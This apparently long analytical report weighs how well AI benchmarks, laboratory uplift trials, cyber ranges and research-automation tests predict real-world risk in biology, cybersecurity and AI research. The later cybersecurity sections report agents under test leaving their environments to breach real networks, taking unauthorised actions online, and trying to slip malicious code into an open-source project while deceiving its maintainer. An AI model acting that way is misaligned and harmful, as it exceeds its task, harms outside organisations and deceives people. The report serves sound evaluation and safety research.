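These are approximations, and the exact test that Hong and colleagues used is somewhat stricter. With five successes in the internet group, 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant under that test, which is about two and a half times the internet group's rate. Similarly, Hong and colleagues calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

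The trial had less statistical power than the researchers had planned because the tasks turned out to be much harder than anyone expected. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference with 90% power. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. Both predictions implied that models would roughly double the success rate. Few people in either group finished, so the trial could detect only large effects.

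"No significant difference" is therefore compatible with models having given a fairly important benefit or having made things slightly worse. But the trial is good evidence against a very large effect. If a regulator had decided in advance that only a fivefold increase mattered, the trial would have been more than big enough to test for it, and the interval for the core sequence, which ends at 2.62, would have ruled it out. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, although on a different, written task.

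Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning trials around the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also argue that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, so the power should be at least 95%. At that power, detecting a fivefold increase from a starting rate of 6.6% would take about 44 people per group, and detecting a doubling would take about 440. A developer who wants to claim that a model is safe should use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect larger than the chosen limit. This is much better evidence of safety than a failure to find a difference, which a developer could get just by running a small trial.

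The uplift ratio is unstable when few people succeed. If one more person with a model had completed the core sequence, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.99, and two more would have raised it to 1.18. If nobody succeeds without a model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made a previously impossible task possible. That is reasonable when the unaided group is large, but if none of ten people succeed without a model and one of ten succeeds with it, luck is enough to explain the difference. Researchers should always report the two success rates alongside the ratio, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give a ratio of 5 but would have very different consequences.

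### Why the two studies gave different results

The difference between the studies may be smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Zhang and colleagues' interval, converted to uplift ratios from a starting accuracy of 5%, runs from about 2.4 to 5.3. The pooled laboratory interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the two overlap slightly. Models probably still helped more at the computer than in the laboratory, for several possible reasons.

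The most obvious thing that written tests omit is hands-on skill, which a demonstration may teach better than text. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Both groups could use YouTube, so the models had to improve on instruction that was already useful.

But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. Cell culture depends heavily on manual technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and models most clearly helped on this task. Molecular cloning involves more planning, which a language model ought to be good at, but models gave no visible benefit there. The researchers' pilot simulations had predicted the reverse, with success rising from 58.5% to 85.5% on cloning and only from 53% to 58% on cell culture. A lack of hands-on skill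 may well hold novices back, but this trial does not show that it is the main reason models helped so little.

The models' wrong answers explain the cloning result better. Hong and colleagues read the participants' conversations and found that models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without models, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. A novice is unlikely to notice such an error before the experiment fails, whereas an expert might notice it immediately.

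*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that SecureBio validated some model-written protocols in a laboratory, but does not say how many, or how many others failed. At most, this suggests that a model's instructions can work when skilled people follow them. It does not show whether a novice could get good instructions from a model and follow them.

Participants may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Some hardly used the models at all. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that more use leads to better results. This evidence is weak, because the estimate was imprecise and people who are struggling probably ask more questions.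 Zhang and colleagues' finding that models did better alone is stronger evidence for poor use as an explanation, at least for written questions. Refusals probably mattered little in the laboratory, because Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters.

The tests and the laboratory tasks differed in more than physical work. A test question describes a problem and has a known answer, but people in the laboratory often had to work out what had gone wrong. Batalis identified this gap between finding a planted mistake and helping a user whose experiment has failed. Participants also had eight weeks, which gave those without models time to catch up. On the pipetting task, half of the people with models had succeeded after about two days and half of those without after about three, but the final success rates were nearly the same. On cell culture, the corresponding times were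 31 and 45 days. A study that records only who eventually succeeds will miss much of this benefit, which could matter a great deal to an attacker who is short of time.

Half of the people in the laboratory trial were studying biological sciences, whereas Zhang and colleagues' cohort of ten was mostly non-scientific. The trial's internet group may therefore have been better at finding and understanding biology online, which would have reduced the measured uplift. Within the trial, though, previous biology experience did not predict success at cell culture, while scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning did.

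Neither study can fully separate these explanations, because the two differed in too many ways. The evidence for wrong answers and poor use is the most direct, and both problems could shrink quickly as models improve and people get better at using them. A shortage of manual skill would last longer. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their trial ended in August 2025, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since.

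The laboratory trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether a novice could manage the whole project alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barriers of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge (the practical know-how people usually learn by watching and doing). Their data support the claim about expertise much better than the claim about tacit knowledge, since none of their tasks required anyone to handle a sample.

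### Earlier trials and the sceptics' case

Before 2026, most public uplift studies asked people to write plans or gather information, and most were small. Zhang and colleagues note that some had only 8 to 10 participants. Hong and colleagues report that the few earlier studies in real laboratories were short, had ten people or fewer, or both.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the main early studies. The table gives their account of them.

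| Study | Participants | Comparison with internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student exercise by Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 | No | Suggested that models could help |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2024 | 100 | Yes | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | Not specified | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

The student exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show that models offered more than a search engine would. The RAND and OpenAI studies had comparison groups, but neither study was large. RAND's 45 participants worked in teams that each wrote a joint plan, so the study had far fewer than 45 independent results. OpenAI's 100 participants were 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students. If half of each group had the model, each comparison was between two sets of 25 people. A comparison of that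 size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is large, at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's later trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4. But Vaccaro and colleagues criticise existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing comparison groups and inconsistent methods.

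Peppin and colleagues concluded from the early studies that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. They argued that no study with an internet comparison had found a significant increase in people's ability to gather information and plan, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at these later stages, and they wanted researchers to examine the whole path to an attack instead of concentrating on the information models can provide.

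The argument about information is weaker now than when it was made. It relied on studies too small to detect a moderate effect, and on models such as GPT-4 that were much weaker than those of mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues have since found a large effect on biology questions, although answering questions is not the same as planning an attack. Later evidence has been kinder to the argument about the rest of the path. Hong and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Peppin and colleagues said was missing, at least for some of the practical stages, and found at most a modest benefit. A sceptic could reasonably cite that result as evidence that written tests had exaggerated the danger from mid-2025 models. However, the power calculation shows why the result should not be read as a finding of no danger.

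### Benchmarks in a hierarchy of evidence

If test scores overstate what novices can do in a laboratory, evaluators might be tempted to abandon the tests and rely on trials. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues against this. It places benchmarks within four levels of evidence about whether AI increases biological risk, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Theoretical arguments.** These include analyses of why past weapons programmes failed, interviews with experts and forecasts. They are cheap, and they persuaded many people to take the risk seriously, but they rarely convince a sceptic.
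2. **Tests of models on a computer.** These range from multiple-choice questions to long tasks in simulated research environments.
3. **Uplift studies in real laboratories.** A large, well-designed trial gives the best evidence that researchers can obtain safely.
4. **Actual incidents and near misses.** Even these might leave doubt, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without AI.

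SecureBio argues for benchmarks largely because they are cheaper and faster than uplift studies. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and much less to run on each new model, while an uplift study with enough participants costs millions. The size of the laboratory trial helps explain the expense. Its 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, about 22,600 hours in total. With 250 people in each group, the total would have been about 74,000 hours, and the result would still have applied only to the models available at the time. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage such a trial once a year, which is too slow to inform decisions about each new model.

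A strong study at a lower level can be more informative than a weak one at a higher level. A good benchmark, for example, is more informative than a weekend experiment with ten friends in a rented laboratory, which SecureBio considers hardly better than an anecdote. SecureBio regards Hong and colleagues' trial as the only uplift study so far that was large enough. Even a large trial can mislead if it tests the wrong people. SecureBio's author suspects that the first person to misuse AI in this way would already be almost capable of the attack and need only a little extra help. Neither of the 2026 studies tested people like that, and Hong and colleagues' explanation of their results implies that such people might gain more from a model than novices do.

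Peppin and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they too want stronger experiments. They disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Their paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argues that the evidence available in 2024 did not justify the popular concern about AI and biological weapons, and that policy should rest on better-tested threat models. SecureBio replies that waiting for laboratory trials is also risky, because wrongly concluding that a model is safe could be catastrophic. Both sides have some stake in the answer, since SecureBio develops benchmarks and several of the researchers who wrote the paper worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral.

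SecureBio is right that benchmarks are worth having, but the two 2026 studies support only part of its case. It plausibly argues that a low score from a properly elicited model can serve as rule-out evidence. The studies could not test this because the models in both did well on benchmarks. Testing it would require giving one group a low-scoring model and seeing whether those people also gained little in the laboratory.

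Models that had matched or beaten experts on written tests gave novices a large advantage on similar tests, but a much smaller and uncertain one in laboratory work. A high score on a biology benchmark is therefore a reason to investigate a model further, and perhaps to add safeguards as a precaution, but it is poor evidence of how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory. SecureBio hopes that researchers can eventually work out which benchmark results correspond to real uplift, so that a few expensive trials could guide the use of many cheaper tests. One large trial of one generation of models is not enough to establish this. SecureBio says that Active Site, which ran the trial, plans follow-up trials to address other threat models and some of the method's weaknesses.

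## Checking cybersecurity and AI research tests against real outcomes

Evaluators can compare proxies for dangerous cybersecurity and AI research capabilities with some real outcomes, although the comparisons are far from perfect. Models have broken into live computer systems during tests that went wrong, and AI developers can see whether their own research is speeding up. In biology, researchers can't safely get much closer to the harm than a laboratory trial with harmless tasks.

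### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. The full attack has 32 steps and ends when the model takes data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours. The model works without human help and can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

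A range tests whether a model can sustain a long project, which shorter exercises may not show. On AISI's separate set of self-contained security tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time. AISI estimates that each of these would take an expert at least eight hours. The model completed the 32-step attack much less reliably.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it does not penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, and could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

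Alarms could greatly reduce the success rate of a 32-step attack. Suppose a model completes the range 60% of the time, and that in a real network each step has an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so the model would succeed about 12% of the time. If the chance of an alert were 1% per step, the model would succeed about 43% of the time. Results from the range don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

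### Results from April to December 2026

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

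These success rates are very uncertain because each is based on only ten attempts. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end of a 95% interval is the true success rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. The upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or fewer times. The table gives intervals calculated this way for every range that models have completed.

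| Range and month of report | Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
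| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The success rates of the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones did not differ significantly. Their intervals overlap a lot, but overlap alone does not rule out a significant difference. If both versions had the same true success rate, results at least this far apart would occur about 37% of the time. By the sample-size formula from the laboratory trial, AISI would have needed about 31 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%.

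A real improvement is still more likely than not, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. That range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In April, the older version got stuck in ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment. As AISI pointed out at the time, this failure was not evidence that the model lacked the skill the range was meant to test.

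By December, AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, in which the target is the research network of a fictional company. A security firm helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers, so models had to find one that nobody had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs and adds that an unrelated fault cut one of GPT-6 Astra's runs short.

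AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The success rate went from zero to 100% between one generation of OpenAI's models and the next. An evaluator who had tested only Sol would have had no warning from the pass rate, although a record of how far Sol got might have given some.

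Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a well-defended company in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range had automatic protection on individual machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. One standard Windows defence was switched off for technical reasons, and the models' safeguards were disabled. A configuration error also gave the models access to protected internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords.

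Other omissions may make the range harder than a typical target, since it has no old, neglected systems and no real users who make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also warns that the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Both points are reasonable, so the same score could overstate the danger to a bank and understate the danger to a small charity.

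A test on a working system would avoid some of these problems. AISI has run several models against a staging version of its own computer system, which has the same detection and defences as the live one. Every model found flaws worth fixing. This is good evidence that models can find real flaws in a system not built as a test, but finding a flaw is only one part of an attack.

### When models under test reached real systems

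In July 2026, models that were taking cybersecurity tests attacked real targets. The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an AI model that discovered new flaws, left its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. The consultancy sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

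AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in its own testing. AISI had run one security challenge 122 times, with seven models and two ranges. It counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

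The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence of hacking ability because the agents broke into someone else's live network, not a simulation. It doesn't show how well the same agents would do against a better-defended target, or how much their success depended on working in large numbers. A cyber range that tests one agent at a time would not measure what hundreds can do together.

AISI's incident is weaker evidence of ability because the most serious attempts failed. It mainly shows a propensity to deceive, since the agents used deception to complete the task, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The serious attempts failed because a careful person examined the code, a defence that most ranges leave out. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

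It is hard to estimate how often models behave like this. Sol's two actions happened in one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 was tested in 43 runs and Sol in 35, which gives rates of about 21% and 3%. But most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the nine runs are not independent. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, which may have pushed it towards a forbidden one. The rates apply to those conditions and would probably be much lower in ordinary use.

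### What earlier tests of these models had found

The capability tests had given reasonable warning of what the models could do. Two months before the incidents, AISI had reported that models could carry out long attacks on undefended networks without help. Developers and evaluators still kept running such models with open internet access and their safety filters off. AISI accepts that it had judged this setup safe for earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as abilities improved.

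Benchmark scores gave much less indication of which models would act against real people. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described Mythos 5 as a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, and noted the argument that GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on several of them. In AISI's incident, one of Anthropic's models was responsible for almost all of the unauthorised behaviour, although those scores would have led a reader to expect similar risks from Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models. The benchmarks may have ranked the models' skills correctly, but they did not measure whether a model would stay within its task.

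Looking only at whether a model passed or failed the range tests would also have been misleading, because a model can be too weak to pass the hardest test and still try something harmful against an easier target. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but in AISI's earlier challenge it acted outside its instructions on the live internet.

Attacks by people using AI are also real outcomes. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack left some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions unavailable for days. As with biological incidents, it is hard to tell whether the attackers needed the AI.

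### Why a lack of incidents shows little

One successful break-in shows that a model could break into that kind of system under those conditions. A period without incidents has several possible explanations. The models may lack the ability, may have it but tend not to use it, or may never have had the opportunity. An incident may also have happened without anyone noticing.

Suppose that a model would break into a real system in one of every 100 test runs with open internet access, and that monitoring would catch half of the break-ins. The chance that 100 runs produce no detected incident is

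(1 − 0.01 × 0.5)^100 ≈ 0.61

An organisation using this model would probably have no incidents in 100 runs, but the chance of having none in 1,000 runs would be under 1%. A lack of incidents is therefore informative only if there were many opportunities for one to occur and somebody was looking carefully.

Before July, few evaluators could claim either with confidence. AISI detected the unusual traffic through its general security monitoring, but it had no monitoring of the evaluation itself. It has since begun to audit older tests for similar behaviour that nobody spotted at the time.

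AISI's precautions after the incident were clearly right, but they also make a lack of new incidents in its tests harder to interpret, because it would be better evidence about AISI's controls than about the models. AISI first paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by October AISI had tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and resumed most of its work. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

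### A 52-fold improvement on one research task

Developers test models on AI research to find out whether they could speed up the development of stronger models so much that safeguards cannot keep pace. Developers use automatically scored research tasks as proxies for this ability, and can compare the results with how fast their own work is progressing.

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

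Yet in July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and had not crossed the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". A model may therefore be able to speed up training code 52 times without transforming the research.

The 52-fold figure measures how much faster the finished code runs than the starting code, not how much sooner a researcher finishes a project. It also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic warns readers not to treat it as a real-world gain in training speed. The figure is more useful for comparing models on the same code.

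Even if Claude did some of the work 52 times as fast, bottlenecks would limit the overall gain. Let *f* be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* how many times faster that share becomes. If the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. If AI does 30% of the work 52 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.7 + 0.3/52, or about 0.706, of the original, which is an overall speed-up of about 1.4 times.

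| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall, if that share is 3 times as fast | Overall, if it is 52 times as fast | Overall, if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 4.64 | 5.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 8.52 | 10.00 |

If AI speeds up 30% of the work, going from 3 times as fast to 52 times as fast on that work raises the overall speed-up only from 1.25 to 1.42. The overall pace therefore rises by about 13% when the test result rises seventeenfold. For an overall speed-up of 2, AI would have to do about 51% of the work at the higher speed. A developer forecasting acceleration therefore needs to know how the share of work that AI speeds up is changing, which the training-code test does not measure.

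The rest of the work may also take longer. Anthropic found that people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. If extra review added 10% of the original working time, the 1.42-fold speed-up would fall to about 1.24. Amdahl's law can also understate the benefit, because it applies to a fixed set of tasks, and Anthropic's staff now use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

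Most of Anthropic's other measures give figures larger than any plausible overall acceleration. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if the estimate were accurate, it would measure individual output, and a company can produce four times as much code without making discoveries four times as fast.

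### Judgement and open-ended research

If execution is becoming fast and cheap, the remaining bottleneck is likely to be judgement, such as deciding which experiments to run and when to abandon an idea. Anthropic tested models' judgement using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time.

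Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had done badly, so the 64% figure does not mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. In another 127 moments, when the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test can still track improvement from one model to the next.

Two studies of whole research projects suggest opposite conclusions. In one, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result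 did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent without a fixed score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave it the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not have looked up the findings. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialised processors to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

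The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reasons for the rejections are more informative than the scores. The agents started with ideas much like the human authors' own, then dropped them after small and badly designed experiments. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. A test with a fixed target could easily miss these failures of judgement, because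 the agent finds out during the test whether each change was an improvement.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the scores were so low that bias alone probably doesn't explain them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and found nearly all the same faults. They have not yet published results for stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5, so the study describes the limits of mid-2026 agents.

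It also suggests that pessimism is not a safe default in forecasting. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical problems underestimated the agents' engineering. They expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which did not happen.

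How much the agents' poor judgement matters depends on how AI research makes progress. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that are good at engineering could speed up the field a great deal without much originality. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading developers depends on open-ended research. Anthropic is in a much better position to find out, and it judges that research has not accelerated dramatically, which suggests that something other than execution still limits the pace.

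### METR's trial with software developers

METR has used randomised trials to try to measure the effect of AI on real work. In the first half of 2025, it asked experienced open-source developers to choose tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Models already did well on programming tests by then, so the result was an early sign that models with high scores may not save experienced people time.

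The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a new trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). The trial included 10 developers from the original study and 47 new ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
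| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% reduction in time means people worked about 1.2 times as fast. Both later intervals are consistent with AI having no effect, but METR thinks AI probably did speed the developers up, and by more than these estimates suggest. Some people refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

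For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. A trial that included all ten would measure an average saving of 22%, but if the developer holds back the two on which AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of 5%. The estimate becomes less accurate as the tools improve, because people become more reluctant to work without them.

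METR describes its data as very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study. One option is to give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop participants from choosing which of their tasks to include. But this would make the trial less realistic, because AI may help partly by changing which tasks people take on.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of the model's ability to work independently had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

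METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate. In the employee survey, the lowest probability anyone could choose was "less than 50%", so sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought there was none. A developer cannot use such a survey to show that a risk is very low.

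The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees could see from the title and introduction that their responses would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed the model had met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR has no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but it points out that following up only on the worrying answers can bias the result.

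METR's most important objection is that Anthropic's argument was about whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate research, when progress could accelerate dramatically long before that. If AI does 90% of the work 52 times as fast and people still choose the direction of the research, the overall speed-up is about 8.5 times by Amdahl's law. Bottlenecks explain why a model with a spectacular test result can have little effect on the overall pace of research, but they do not guarantee that the effect will stay small, because each further share of the work that AI takes over makes a larger difference.

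METR agreed that the risk was very low largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also noted that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. This absence of reports is stronger evidence than a clean record in a few hundred cybersecurity tests, because a great many people had the opportunity to attempt such automation, and large-scale success would be hard to miss. However, developers can only get this evidence after release.

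The review was not fully independent because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May, one assessing the report as it stood and one taking account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. But external review has not become routine. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that can request an outside review of the August edition had not done so.

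### Which way each proxy erred

The proxies in these two fields erred in different directions. In the table, "overstated" means the proxy made AI look more capable or useful than the closer evidence did.

| Proxy | Direction of error | Confidence in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended range, as a guide to attacks on well-defended organisations | Probably overstated | Moderate, because nobody has measured success against active defenders |
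| AISI's forecast for Zero Energy | Understated | High |
| Cyber benchmarks, as a guide to the danger of running the models in tests | Understated, because they did not measure conduct | High |
| Anthropic's training-code test, as a guide to overall acceleration | Overstated | High |
| Research tasks with fixed scores, as a guide to open-ended research | Overstated | Moderate, because the comparison rests on two papers |
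| METR's later developer trial, as a guide to time saved | Probably understated | Moderate |
| Anthropic's 16-person survey, as a guide to automation risk | Unknown | Low, because the answer options were too coarse |

Real outcomes are more dramatic in cybersecurity than in AI research, but they are harder to compare with test results because the incidents involved different models, targets and conditions from the ranges. AISI has also so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. To learn whether a range predicts success against a defended organisation, evaluators would have to run the same models on both, with the organisation's consent and a security team trying to stop the models.

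## Predicting expensive measurements from cheap ones

Testing one model on a cyber range and against a defended organisation would give evaluators only one pair of results, and developers release new models far faster than anyone could repeat both tests. Evaluators would therefore like to use a few expensive trials to learn how far they can trust scores from cheap tests, and then use those scores between trials.

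Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. A trial that measures how long patients live can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this measurement a surrogate endpoint when they intend it to stand in for the outcome that matters to patients.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A good surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), Prentice proposed that it should also capture the whole effect of the treatment on that outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the main requirement is roughly

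P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This means that once researchers know a patient's result on the surrogate, they can't predict the outcome any better by also knowing which treatment the patient had. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure. The equation holds if patients with the same blood pressure have the same risk of death whether or not they take the drug. If the drug also damages the liver, the equation fails, because people who take it die more often than people with the same blood pressure who don't.

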